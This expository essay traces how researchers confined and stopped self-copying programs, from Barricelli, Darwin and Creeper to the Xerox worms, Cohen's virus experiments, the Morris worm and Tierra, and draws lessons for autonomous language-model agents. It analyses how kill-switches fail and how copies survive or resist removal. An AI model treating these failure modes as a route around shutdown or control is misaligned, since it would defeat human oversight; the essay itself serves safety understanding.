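# Containing digital organisms: isolation and kill-switches in artificial-life research, and what they teach about autonomous agents

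## What a digital organism is and why containing one is a special problem

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself, occasionally makes errors and passes them on, so that a population of such programs evolves by natural selection. Researchers breed digital organisms to run experiments on evolution that would be slow or impossible with living things. The work belongs to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in man-made systems. The field took its name from a workshop that Christopher Langton held in 1987. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, credit the workshop with reviving an older line of research.

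Anyone who writes a self-copying program has to think about how to confine it and how to remove it. Containment means any arrangement that keeps a program from acting or copying itself outside a set boundary. Ordinary software poses only a modest problem, because someone can simply stop the program. A self-copying program can grow back from a single surviving copy, and if it also evolves, the new copies may differ from the old ones. Engineers now face a related problem with language-model agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so that they can act on computers over many steps, but digital organisms are the older and much simpler case.

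### Who does the copying

Evolution needs copying, heritable variation and selection. It doesn't need any particular molecule or material, a point Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If any of the three conditions is missing, evolution stalls. A program that copies itself perfectly only multiplies, and if every variant leaves the same number of descendants on average, the mix of variants changes only by chance.

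Avida, the software platform that researchers in this field use most, meets the conditions. Each organism is a list of instructions, its genome, together with a virtual processor that executes them. Some of the instructions make the organism copy itself. It sets aside new memory, writes its genome there one instruction at a time, and splits off the result as a new organism. Occasionally it writes a random instruction in place of the right one, which is a mutation, as *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains. According to Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, most Avida experiments start from an ancestor of only 20 instructions that does nothing except copy itself. If one instruction in a hundred were miscopied, the chance of a perfect copy would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one offspring in five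 would differ from its parent.

Selection then happens without anyone choosing which variants survive. Memory and processor time are limited, so a variant that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more descendants and crowds out the rest. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Ray (1991) compared processor time to the energy that organic life draws from the sun, and memory to the space it occupies.

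In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the kind engineers use to design an antenna or a robot's gait, a surrounding program scores, selects and copies the candidates. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, list the steps: generate random candidates, score each one with a fitness function, select the good ones, make varied copies of them, and return to the scoring. For a walking robot, the fitness function might measure how far each controller gets before the robot falls. The candidates are data structures and, as Ray pointed out, do not contain the mechanism of their own replication. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, call the surrounding program a "centrally orchestrated main loop". Anyone who stops this loop also stops the replication, because nothing else in the system can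 copy the candidates.

In a digital organism every copy contains the copying code. This is the root of the containment problem.

The two designs are less distinct than they sound. Avida gives extra processor time to organisms that perform logical operations, so the experimenter still influences which organisms reproduce most. And the organisms that Schmidgall and Hays bred, small neural networks that play video games, carry no copying code. Instead, at each time step the system gives every living network some chance of having a mutated copy placed in a neighbouring cell. Their experiments still show that a rule for ending an organism's life can shape what evolves, which matters to anyone who plans to stop an evolving program. They set no score to maximise, but a network that stayed alive longer had more chances to leave copies. In the version built on the arcade game Space Invaders, a network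 died when the game ended, whether it lost or won by shooting the last alien. The population evolved to shoot every alien except one and then dodge that one's fire, a strategy nobody had asked for.

### The machine around the organism

Most digital organisms don't run directly on a real processor. They run on a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software with its own memory and instruction set. The real computer running the simulation is called the host machine. A program called the interpreter, which does not evolve, imitates the virtual machine's processor. It fetches the organism's next instruction, decodes it (looks up which operation it stands for), carries it out on the imitated memory and registers, and repeats.

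This arrangement limits an organism to the operations that the interpreter offers. If the instruction set has no instruction for writing to a disk, no organism can evolve the ability to write to one unless the interpreter has a fault. Ray chose this design for his system, Tierra, partly because he worried that organisms evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms whose changing code would make them hard to eradicate. He argued that organisms on a virtual machine are only data to the real computer, no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

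The world of a digital organism is simulated, but the program physically occupies memory and copies itself there. Adami compares this to real bacteria growing in a Petri dish, where only the dish and its nutrients are artificial. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* likewise treats the evolution of these organisms as an actual instance of the process in an unusual material. If that is right, which seems hard to deny at least for copying, safety depends on the simulated world that contains the organism, because nothing about the organism itself makes it harmless.

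Ray also avoided real machine code because it is brittle, meaning that random changes to it tend to produce programs that don't work. He conceded that this might make his safety worry moot, since the share of possible programs that work in ordinary machine code is "virtually zero". Brittleness therefore protects the outside world by accident, but it also hinders evolution, so designers of artificial-life systems build languages that tolerate change. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* describes one in which any ordering of instructions is valid, though not necessarily useful.

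Two other kinds of self-copying program run on real computers without any such enclosure. A computer virus copies itself by inserting itself into other programs. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network and, according to the engineering society IEEE, which cites a United States government glossary, differs from a virus in that it runs as a complete program by itself. Neither ordinarily evolves. Ray thought this was fortunate and expected it to remain true. Adami explains that ordinary viruses copy themselves without the errors that evolution requires. People usually write the new variants. Viruses and worms therefore show what it takes to remove a program that multiplies but does not ordinarily adapt to attempts to remove it.

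### Boundaries, limits and kill-switches

A boundary restricts what a program can reach. Examples are the virtual machine, a disconnected computer, and a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running untrusted software. How much protection a boundary gives depends on its peripherals, meaning every channel through which the contained program can affect the outside world, such as a disk, a network connection, or a tool. A program with no peripherals is very safe but useless for most purposes.

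Resource limits cap how many copies can exist or how fast they can multiply, by fixing the memory, the processor time or the number of new copies per day. A cap makes the population easier to count and clear, though it does not make any single copy less able to do damage. It also reduces the number of copying events, each of which could introduce a mutation.

Termination, finally, removes copies that already exist. Eiben and colleagues explain why isolation cannot always replace it. They discuss physical things that reproduce and evolve, such as robots or engineered bacteria, and warn of "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, perhaps with new and unwanted features. Secure isolation would reduce this danger, but it would also defeat the purpose of an organism meant to eat waste in the open or a medical robot meant to work inside a patient. For those cases, they want a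 kill-switch that lets human supervisors shut the system down.

A kill-switch can be external or built-in. An external kill-switch acts through the operating system, the network or the operator, for example by ending the process, blocking the connection or cutting the power. A built-in kill-switch, such as an expiry date, is part of the program's own code, so the program copies it when it copies itself. The suicide genes that biologists put into engineered microbes are the equivalent in living organisms.

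The distinction hardly matters for a program that never changes, and a built-in switch can even be the better choice because it travels with every copy. In an evolving program, however, the switch passes through the same error-prone copying as the rest of the code, so mutation can break it. A copy with a broken switch keeps reproducing after its relatives have stopped. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) write that it would be risky to rely on the features of individual robots, because evolution changes those features. They add that anyone who builds safe goals into a robot should also check that each newly made robot still has them. They prefer an external control, in which robots would reproduce only in a central facility where operators could count them, test them, cap the daily output and, if necessary, shut down reproduction.

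Mutation cannot delete a switch that is outside the organisms, but it can change how they respond to the switch or whether the operator knows they are there. Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the facility, and consider it more realistic that they would stop sharing the data people use to monitor them. They also discuss making robots depend on an ingredient whose supply humans control. Although the supply is outside the robot, the need for it is a trait of the robot that evolution might remove.

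### The arithmetic of incomplete removal

Suppose 1,024 copies of a program exist, their number doubles every hour, and an operator triggers a stop that removes 99 per cent of them. About ten copies remain. They need log₂(100) doublings to grow back to 1,024, so the stop sets the population back by only about 6.6 hours.

If the survivors were merely lucky, for example because their machines happened to be switched off, a second stop works as well as the first. The outcome then depends on how soon each stop follows the last. A second stop straight after the first leaves an expected 0.1 copies and, if each copy survives or dies independently, a 90 per cent chance that none is left. Stops every six hours also eliminate the population eventually, because it grows 64-fold between stops and shrinks 100-fold at each, but it takes seven stops to bring the expected number of copies below one. Stops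 every seven hours never eliminate it, because it grows 128-fold between them.

Now change one assumption. Let the stop remove every ordinary copy, but let one copy in a thousand resist it because of something in its code that its descendants inherit. About one copy survives. Ten doublings later there are 1,024 copies again, and all of them resist. The operator who triggers the stop a second time removes nothing. ("About one" is an average. If resistance falls on copies independently, there is roughly a 36 per cent chance that no resistant copy existed and the first stop finished the job.)

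In real cases, some copies probably survive a stop by luck and others by inherited resistance, and the balance shifts quickly towards resistance. If each stop removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies and none of the resistant ones, the resistant share of the population rises from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent after one stop and 91 per cent after two. An operator who watched only the totals would see the first stop remove about 99 per cent of the population, the second about 90 per cent and the third only about 9 per cent.

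Bacteriologists know both situations. *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence* (Balaban, Helaine and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes resistance, which bacteria inherit, from persistence, in which a small part of a population outlasts the drug and then regrows into a population just as susceptible as before. *An overview of the antimicrobial resistance mechanisms of bacteria* puts persisters at around 1 per cent of a culture that has stopped growing, which happens to match the proportion of lucky survivors above. Some heritable mutations enlarge the fraction of persisters. A program's chance of surviving by luck can also be partly heritable, so an operator who finds that survivors were only lucky has reason to check whether their descendants are luckier.

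Eradication requires copies to disappear faster than they appear until none is left. If the population doubles every hour, removing half of all copies each hour only holds the number steady. Removing 60 per cent shrinks the population by a fifth each hour, so 1,024 copies take about 31 hours to fall to one. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, state the same condition as a threshold. Their birth rate is the daily chance that an infected machine passes the virus on, and their death rate is the daily chance that somebody finds the infection and cleans it up. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the virus spread and then levelled off as removals balanced new infections. When the birth rate was 10 per cent below the death rate, small outbreaks appeared and died out. Even a virus above the threshold may die out by chance before it spreads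 widely.

A single large effort does not permanently move a population below the threshold. In early March 1992, alarmed by news of a virus that would overwrite disks on March 6, computer owners around the world checked their machines and removed viruses of every kind. White and colleagues recorded fewer incidents over the next few months, followed by an increase whose pattern they call complicated. The clean-up had cut the number of copies without permanently changing the rates.

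For an evolving program the rates can change, because the chance that a removal method works on a given copy depends partly on that copy's code. Resource limits therefore have a further benefit, since a smaller population produces resistant copies less often. Suppose one copying in a million produces a resistant copy. A population capped at 1,024 that replaces itself every hour will produce one about every 41 days, on average, while a population of a million will produce one every hour. An operator facing the small population has weeks in which an imperfect stop, repeated quickly enough, can still remove every copy.

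## 1953–1988: self-copying programs before artificial life

Programs that copied themselves were running more than thirty years before artificial life got its name at the 1987 workshop. Their programmers confined and stopped them in very different ways. A limit on the number of copies failed at Xerox and again on the Internet in 1988.

### Numbers under a rule, programs under an umpire

On the evening of 3 March 1953, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli started an evolution experiment on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the Institute's *An Artificially Created Universe*, the experiment's world occupied five kilobytes, and Barricelli drew playing cards from a shuffled deck for its random numbers. Cosmos' *Nils Aall Barricelli* describes that world as a row of 512 numbers. A fixed rule produced each new row from the one before.

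Barricelli sets out the simplest version of such a rule in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*. A positive number copies itself into the next row, as many squares to the right as its value, and a negative number copies itself to the left in the same way. When two numbers land on the same square, they produce a mutation, which is their sum minus the number directly above that square. For example, a 3 on square 1 and a −2 on square 6 both land on square 4. If the number above square 4 is 5, the new number is 3 − 2 − 5, or −4.

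Barricelli thought that numbers under this rule would adapt a little but never become more than plain numbers, so he used rules that forced them to reproduce in groups. He called the resulting evolution promising in his 1954 paper on the Princeton runs, newly translated into English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026). Taylor and colleagues list groups that copied themselves, groups that exchanged material, and parasites among the things he saw.

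Containment took no effort. Reproduction ended whenever the surrounding program stopped, as in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. A parasite could harm other groups in the row, but under the rule it could not affect anything else.

In 1961, programmers at Bell Laboratories had self-copying programs in machine code fight over the memory of an IBM 7090. *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), a letter by three of them, Vyssotsky, McIlroy and Morris, includes the original rules from August 1961. Each player wrote a species of program. All the species shared a stretch of memory called the arena, usually 10,000 locations long, where each program tried to copy itself into free space and destroy members of other species. An umpire program outside the arena tracked which programs occupied which locations. A program had to call the umpire to inspect a location, kill its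 occupant or claim space for a copy. If it made an unreasonable request, the umpire exterminated its whole species.

The rules also barred a program from looking outside the arena, from changing memory beyond its own block without notifying the umpire, and from using input or output. Nothing in the machine enforced these bans, because the processor executed the programs directly. The players knew that an interpreter would have enforced them, but they estimated that direct execution made the game 20 or 30 times faster. They relied instead on an honesty rule under which everyone could read everyone else's code after each round. That seems reasonable among colleagues whose games lasted less than a minute, though it reveals a violation only after the program has run.

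Under the game's original rules, a small enough program could make itself impossible to kill. Each program could protect up to 20 of its own locations, and an attacker that probed a protected location lost control to the program it was attacking. McIlroy wrote a program only 15 locations long, which could have protected all of them, so the players lowered the limit. They could do this easily because the limit was part of the game's rules, not the program.

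A couple of weeks into the game, Morris wrote the species that ended it. Its members searched for the unprotected part of an enemy by striking a certain distance into it. If the strike worked, the program used the same distance on its next victim. If not, it tried another. New copies started with a distance that had already worked, so the programs passed on a setting that defeated a particular defence, although Morris had written all the rest of the code himself.

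### Creeper, Reaper and a rumour

In 1971 Bob Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, without leaving copies behind. It demonstrated RSEXEC, a service he was developing that let a program move to another machine and continue running there. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version of Creeper that sometimes copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, that moved through the network and tried to find copies of Creeper and log them out. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes this work in a short history of programs that span several machines.

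Tomlinson's own account of Creeper, in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), is less dramatic than later retellings, which often present Creeper as the first virus and Reaper as the cure. The operators of the other machines had agreed to install RSEXEC, at most 28 sites ran the operating system that Creeper needed, and the demonstration ran only a few times, mostly on the company's own computers. Tomlinson remembered no unintended problems. He was speaking more than forty years later and had kept no code, but Shoch and Hupp, writing about a decade after the demonstration, mention no trouble either.

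Tomlinson wrote Reaper knowing that a program might not detect that it had already visited a site, and might then keep jumping and copying forever. Reaper kept a list of the machines it had visited, and there were so few that it could check every one unless the network broke apart. It still had what Tomlinson called the problem of knowing when its job was finished. The list does not quite solve this, because a copy of Creeper could move from a machine Reaper had not yet checked to one it had just left. Operators could have kept Creeper off a machine more reliably by removing RSEXEC, the only means by which Creeper could travel, but nobody needed to.

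The computer scientist A. K. Dewdney later heard a more dramatic version of the story, in which copies of Creeper crowded out useful work at a large company until somebody released Reaper. He decided to recreate something like it, and in May 1984 he introduced Core War to readers of *Scientific American*. Bell Laboratories describes Core War as an updated Darwin.

Core War replaced Darwin's honesty rule with a simulated machine. Players write programs in an invented language, and an interpreter runs them in a simulated memory of 8,000 addresses, executing one instruction from each program in turn. The addresses form a ring, so an instruction that refers to address 8,005 reaches address 5. A program can wreck its opponent or itself, but it cannot refer to any location in the host machine's own memory. A program loses when the interpreter reaches an instruction in it that cannot be executed,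 and a time limit ends any game in which neither program fails. New variants come from the players rather than from evolution, although Steen Rasmussen and colleagues later built a version that evolves.

### The worms at Xerox PARC

The runaway program in Dewdney's story was a rumour, but Shoch and Hupp had a real one at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network. An Alto had memory for only one program at a time, so people tended to close theirs before going home (Cox 2008, *Worms and Distributed Computations*). At night many of the machines ran only a memory test. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them for computations that spread over many machines and shrank back when people returned to work. They called these programs "worms", after a program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* that the characters cannot kill.

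A worm consisted of segments, each on its own machine. In the simplest design, every segment stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. In the Xerox experiments, each segment also kept a list of the others and regularly sent them its status. If a segment stayed silent for too long, the rest presumed it dead, removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement. Each round of reports in a worm of n segments took n × (n − 1) messages, which is 6 for a worm of three but 9,900 for a worm of 100. Many worms were small, since three or four segments were enough to survive the loss of a machine.

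Several things confined a worm. It could not take over a machine that was running another program, because an Alto had to accept a request to restart. Users could take a machine back at any time by restarting it. People sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle machine, so Shoch and Hupp left the code for operating a disk out of every worm. They never found a worm trying to write to one. This resembles a virtual machine with no instruction for writing to disk, but it is weaker, because the disk was attached to the real computer and only the program lacked the means to use it. A worm could also reach storage on the network's file servers.

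Controlling a worm's growth was the hardest part. The target size was fixed, but each segment had to estimate the actual size from the messages it received. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and the repeater between them is disconnected. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as failed and starts a replacement on another machine. When the repeater is reconnected, four machines are running a worm that should occupy two, although every segment has followed the rule. A link that works in only one direction causes a similar problem, because one segment's list then shows a complete worm while another's shows a missing segment.

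Faster reactions did not solve this problem, because a worm that reacted to a single lost message might replace a segment that was still running and then have to remove the extra one. Worms that reacted too slowly ran with too few segments, and some died out.

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight to exercise the control mechanism. The next morning they found dozens of machines dead. If anyone restarted the memory test on one of them, the test ran briefly before the worm took the machine again, loaded its program and crashed. They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted in transit between machines, in the code that a new segment runs first. If so, segments that were already running could keep sending out copies that failed at once. Each failure left the worm a segment short, so it kept looking for another machine. The size limit could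 not stop this because it counted only segments that reported in, which the crashed ones never did.

Finding the remaining segments by hand was hopeless because the building was large, nobody could tell which machines were still running the worm, and some machines were behind locked doors. But Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent out a packet that stopped every running worm on the network, whatever else it was doing. The packet could not repair machines that had already crashed, and nobody could restart a crashed Alto over the network, so 100 crashed machines were left around the building.

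This stop was partly external and partly built-in. Shoch and Hupp sent the message from outside the worm, so they didn't need to know where the segments were, and no fault in a segment could disable the sender. But each segment needed its own working code to recognise and obey the message. The copying error they suspected was in the start-up code. An error that disabled the response to the stop message but left the copying code intact would have been worse, because faulty segments could have passed the error on and the message would have stopped only the healthy ones. One suspected error is too little evidence to estimate how likely that was, but it is enough to show that a built-in switch can also break in programs that weren't designed to evolve.

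Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others was programmed to shut down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, logged changes in each segment, and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew beyond set limits. The watcher did not rely on any single segment's record of the worm's size. Shoch and Hupp still did not fully understand why some worms grew out of control, but after the initial test period the worms ran without a fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

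Shoch and Hupp's simplest worm shows why an expiry date on each copy may not end a population. The worm did nothing except keep itself running, and each of its segments had a timer that ended it after a random interval. Shoch and Hupp added the timers to make segments die more often, so that they could test how well the worm replaced them. The worm kept running even as its segments expired. To stop it with such timers, they would also have had to switch off replacement.

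They did switch it off during another experiment, which used a worm to load a network test onto as many as 120 machines. Ending that worm safely also took some planning, because the machines could have overwhelmed the server that supplied their memory test if they had all tried to reload it at once. Each machine therefore waited a roughly random time before it left.

### Cohen's virus experiments

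The users at Xerox had agreed to let worms into their idle machines. Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wanted to know how far a self-copying program could spread on a computer that people were using, even if the computer's security worked as designed. His teachers had doubts, and one of his advisers, Irvin Reed, remembered thinking the idea might be a will-o'-the-wisp, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A University Professor's 'Startling' Experiments Began It All*.

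According to *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), Cohen conceived the first experiment on 3 November 1983 for a weekly seminar on computer security, where Len Adleman thought of the name "virus". He wrote the program in eight hours on a busy Unix machine, and within a week he had the administrators' permission for five runs. Cohen later defined a virus as a program that infects others by making them include "a possibly evolved copy of itself" (quoted in Spafford, *The Internet Worm Incident*). His own virus did not evolve, and he deliberately avoided relying on software bugs because he wanted to test the security policy, not the quality of the programming.

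As a precaution, Cohen performed every infection by hand, so the virus could not multiply without him. It did no damage and only produced reports. He added traces so that it could not spread undetected, used the system's access controls to limit it, kept the code in separately encrypted pieces, and cleaned the infected files afterwards.

In each of the five runs, the virus gave him full rights over the system in under an hour. The average was under 30 minutes and the shortest time under five. He had expected to succeed, but the speed surprised him, and the virus infected even people who knew that an attack was under way. A hostile attacker with full rights could have interfered with any means of stopping the virus that was kept on the same machine, so administrators would have had to act within the hour, and perhaps within five minutes.

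The administrators then forbade any more security experiments on their system, including traces Cohen had planned to add to track possible viruses. He spent months negotiating for tests on three other operating systems and on a network connecting several such machines, but was again refused permission. He had offered to let system programmers and security officers observe and oversee everything, but the security officer would not read any of the proposals. The administrators also refused to give him activity logs with the sensitive material removed, which would have let him study the threat without running a virus.

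Cohen, who later made a case for useful viruses, called this a fear reaction. He argued that a ban stops only the people who would have obeyed the rules anyway, and leaves everyone ignorant of the danger. He seems clearly right about the logs and traces, since neither could have spread anything. The refusal of further live tests is easier to defend, because the Unix administrators had just seen a student gain complete control of a shared computer five times, and had relied largely on his care to protect it.

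Cohen did get to run one more live test, which avoided this objection by isolating the machine. In July 1984, after another few months of negotiation, he had two weeks on a Univac 1108 that separated users by security level. The machine was dedicated to the test, with a system disk, one terminal, one printer and accounts that existed only for the experiment. The virus made its first infection after 18 hours of work. After 26 hours, Cohen showed about ten administrators, programmers and security officers that it could spread between users and from a lower security level to a higher one. It infected one file at a time, which let them follow its progress.

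In August he also got permission to measure how people shared programs on a Unix system. A few users accounted for most of the sharing, so he concluded that protecting those few would greatly slow a virus.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 somebody released a worm on the Internet, which then connected just over 60,000 computers. The worm ran only on Sun 3 workstations and on VAX computers with certain versions of Unix. Within days the *New York Times* named Robert T. Morris as the worm's author, and a report from Cornell University reached the same conclusion. The most visible harm came from copies piling up on machines until some could do no other work and a few failed completely.

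The worm contained a limit on its growth. Each copy was meant to look for other copies on the same machine, and if it found one, a random choice decided which of the two should quit. But one copy in seven skipped this check and never made it later. Spafford, who helped fight the worm at Purdue University, calls these copies "immortal" and thinks they were probably the main reason for the overload. A copy that was due to quit also did a lot of other work first, and two copies could fail to make contact on a heavily loaded machine, so the limit became less reliable as the machine filled up.

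If the check always worked, a machine would end up with one copy, however many arrived. With the override, one arrival in seven stays for good, so 70 arrivals leave about 10 immortal copies and 210 leave about 30, plus perhaps one ordinary copy. After 20 arrivals, the chance that a machine has received no immortal copy is (6/7)²⁰, or less than 5 per cent. Delayed quitting adds to the total. If a copy arrives every ten minutes and each ordinary one takes an hour to quit, about five copies due to quit will be running at any moment.

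Arrivals on this scale did occur. The University of Pennsylvania's logs recorded 210 infection attempts in 12 hours, although none of its machines was susceptible. At the University of Utah, repeated infections raised one machine's load average (roughly the number of processes running or waiting to run) to 100 within about an hour. Every surviving copy also tried to infect other machines, so failing to limit copies on one computer led to more arrivals at others.

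Spafford suggests that Morris may have added the override to stop administrators from setting up a fake worm that responded to the check and made real copies quit. If so, Morris broke his own limit on growth to disable a kill-switch, because the same code served as both.

Each new copy had the same one-in-seven chance of being immortal whether or not its parent was, so copies that survived such a trick would have done so by luck rather than inherited resistance. But an immortal copy stayed immortal for as long as it ran, so repeating the trick would have removed most of the new copies and none of the immortal ones.

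Nobody knows exactly how many machines were affected. Spafford writes only of "thousands". The often-repeated figure of 6,000 is exactly a tenth of 60,000, which suggests a rule of thumb more than a count. Infections were hard to count because the worm deleted its files after loading itself into memory, so a restart could remove both the worm and the evidence. Even a single site could be unsure of its own total. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines at one of its centres and found between a third and a half of them infected.

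The worm had no equivalent of the Xerox stop packet. People had to remove it from each machine and repair the flaws it exploited, while sharing instructions over the network it was clogging. At 3.34 on the first morning Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning with brief directions for stopping the worm. The warning took well over 24 hours to get through because of the load on machines and networks. A message that Spafford sent at 8.18 that morning reached the University of Maryland at nine in the evening. Some sites had disconnected themselves as a quarantine, which also delayed their repairs. At Purdue, machines with the first repair became infected again because it closed only one of the routes the worm used.

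The worm declined quickly once the full set of repairs had spread. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that it was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours of its appearance. Unlike the clean-up of March 1992, the repairs permanently lowered the rate of new infections. However, monitors recorded infection attempts until early December, apparently from copies still running.

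Reynolds reports that some people thought the worm had escaped during testing, while others thought its author had released it deliberately to expose flaws that the computer community knew about but had neglected. Both groups agreed that nobody should release a worm for either reason. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which set policy for the network, told researchers to take great care because an experiment on the Internet could affect all its users. The board added: "Negligence in the conduct of Internet-wide experiments is both irresponsible and unacceptable."

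## 1989–1994: Tierra and the virtual computer as containment

In the autumn of 1989, nine months after the Internet Activities Board's warning, Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, was planning to breed self-copying programs that would evolve. He had studied vines in Costa Rican rain forests and had bought his first computer only the year before. He meant to write his organisms in the machine code of a real personal computer and let them compete for its memory. Levy (1992) reports in *Artificial life* that Ray planned to keep this computer isolated, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and its serial port, through which it could exchange data with other machines.

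The bars would have made it harder to copy the organisms onto a floppy disk or send them down a cable. But Levy points out that somebody careless or malicious could still have carried them to another computer. They might then have reached the international networks from one of the university's shared mainframes. Natural selection would have favoured the organisms that people found hardest to remove, which Levy compares to insects that DDT no longer kills.

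### The suggestion at Los Alamos

Ray found Christopher Langton, the organiser of the 1987 workshop, by asking on several computer networks whether anyone shared his interest. In October 1989 he visited the artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute. In Levy's account, Langton and the physicist Doyne Farmer suggested that Ray invent an imaginary computer and simulate it on a real one. Alan Turing had shown that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so the new machine did not have to be built. Ray could write the organisms in a language that only the imaginary computer could run.

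A program written for a virtual computer can easily leave on any disk, but it can't run outside without that virtual computer. Physical barriers make it harder for a program to leave, but one that gets past them works as well outside as it did inside.

Ray remembered the visit differently. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), he writes that Langton, Farmer and two of their colleagues doubted that his programs could evolve, because random changes to ordinary machine code would produce only junk. Steen Rasmussen, who was already running similar experiments, was the only one in the group with full faith in the plan. Ray mentions no suggestion about safety, and presents the virtual computer as his own way of designing a language that could survive mutation.

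The two accounts are compatible, since Levy also reports the doubts about mutation. Levy's version is probably right in substance, because Ray, in his 1991 paper, calls safety the most urgent reason for a virtual computer, and Farmer was writing about containment within months of the visit. It is less clear how much safety, rather than the hope of getting evolution to work, persuaded Ray to change his plan.

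He wrote the new system, Tierra, in about two months. It first ran successfully on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom.

### How Tierra confines an organism

Tierra keeps its organisms in a block of the host machine's memory, usually 60,000 instructions long, that Ray called the soup. Each organism has its own virtual processor, with four registers for addresses and numbers, a ten-word stack for temporary storage, an error flag, and an instruction pointer that holds the address of the next instruction.

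If an organism's pointer holds the address 10,040, the interpreter fetches the instruction at that address in the soup, decodes it and carries it out. Unless the instruction was a jump, the interpreter then adds one to the pointer, so the next instruction comes from 10,041. After a short turn, the interpreter moves on to the next organism, so hundreds of organisms share one real processor.

The decoding step confines the organism. A Tierran instruction is a five-bit number, so there are exactly 32, and the interpreter has an operation for each. Some do simple arithmetic, some move data or jump, and a few serve reproduction, such as those that reserve memory for an offspring and split it off. None reads a disk, sends data through a port or calls the host's operating system. Mutation can turn any instruction into any other, but it cannot add a new one to the set. As Ray put it, there is no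 connection between the Tierran world and the physical one.

Tierran instructions also contain no numerical addresses. A jump instruction is followed by a short pattern of two do-nothing instructions, 0 and 1, and the interpreter searches the nearby soup for the complementary pattern. A jump followed by 0001, for example, leads to the nearest 1110. If the search fails, the interpreter sets the error flag and ignores the jump. Ray wanted the virtual processor to ignore every meaningless instruction, because mutation constantly produces them. This also protects the host, since an error in an organism doesn't crash the computer.

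A second boundary, inside the soup, keeps organisms from destroying one another. Each organism may write only to the block of memory it occupies and to one other block it has reserved for an offspring. It may read and even execute any other organism's code, which allowed parasites that borrow their neighbours' copying code to evolve. The host's safety doesn't depend on this write protection, because an organism without it could have overwritten the whole soup but not the host's files.

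### The ancestor on the host's disk

Ray started each run with an organism of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy.

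Tierra saved such programs to the host's disk. A part of the software called the genebank manager did this automatically for new genotypes once they had shown that they could copy themselves accurately. Ray reports that it collected more than 29,000 self-replicating genotypes in several days of running, and by the standard of the metal bars, all of them had escaped.

On the disk, Tierra's ancestor is a list of 80 small numbers. No instruction pointer refers to it and no interpreter runs it. Opened in a word processor, the file would show a few meaningless characters. If someone forced the host's processor to execute it, the processor would decode the numbers as its own instructions. The laptop had an Intel 80386, for which most byte values from 0 to 31 stand for arithmetic and logical operations. The patterns that mark the ancestor's beginning and end would have no meaning, and the host has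 no single instruction that searches for a matching pattern or splits off an offspring, so the most likely result is a crash.

The file is inert on any other computer for the same reason, unless that computer also has Tierra. Ray offered the software to anyone who wanted it, so other computers soon had it. A saved ancestor would start to multiply there as soon as the user loaded it, but only inside that computer's soup. Ray started new runs from saved genotypes in this way. Distributing Tierra is much safer than distributing a working virus because the interpreter that runs an organism also confines it.

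### Safety, portability and brittleness

Ray's 1991 paper gives three reasons for using a virtual computer, including safety and portability. Organisms written in the code of one real computer would become obsolete with it, whereas a virtual computer can move to new hardware. By 1996, according to Ray's *The Virtual Machine*, Tierra ran on DOS, Windows, Macintosh, Unix, VMS and Amiga systems. Portability also gave Ray access to faster machines. His laptop executed about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, and for long runs he used minicomputers and mainframes that executed about a million a minute, five times the laptop's rate. Levy had worried about machines of this kind, and running evolving native code on them would have been reckless, but Tierra ran on them as an ordinary program.

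The remaining reason was the brittleness of ordinary machine code. Ray claimed that almost no possible program in it works, so any mutation is almost certain to break one that does. *The Virtual Machine* adds practical obstacles. Real computers do not normally flip bits at random, code full of random changes soon crashes them, and their operating systems do not kill old programs to make room for new ones. Someone could modify a real computer to get around these problems. Ray thought programs evolved on it might then spread to other computers of the same kind, but would be unlikely to keep evolving or even reproduce there unless those computers had the same modifications.

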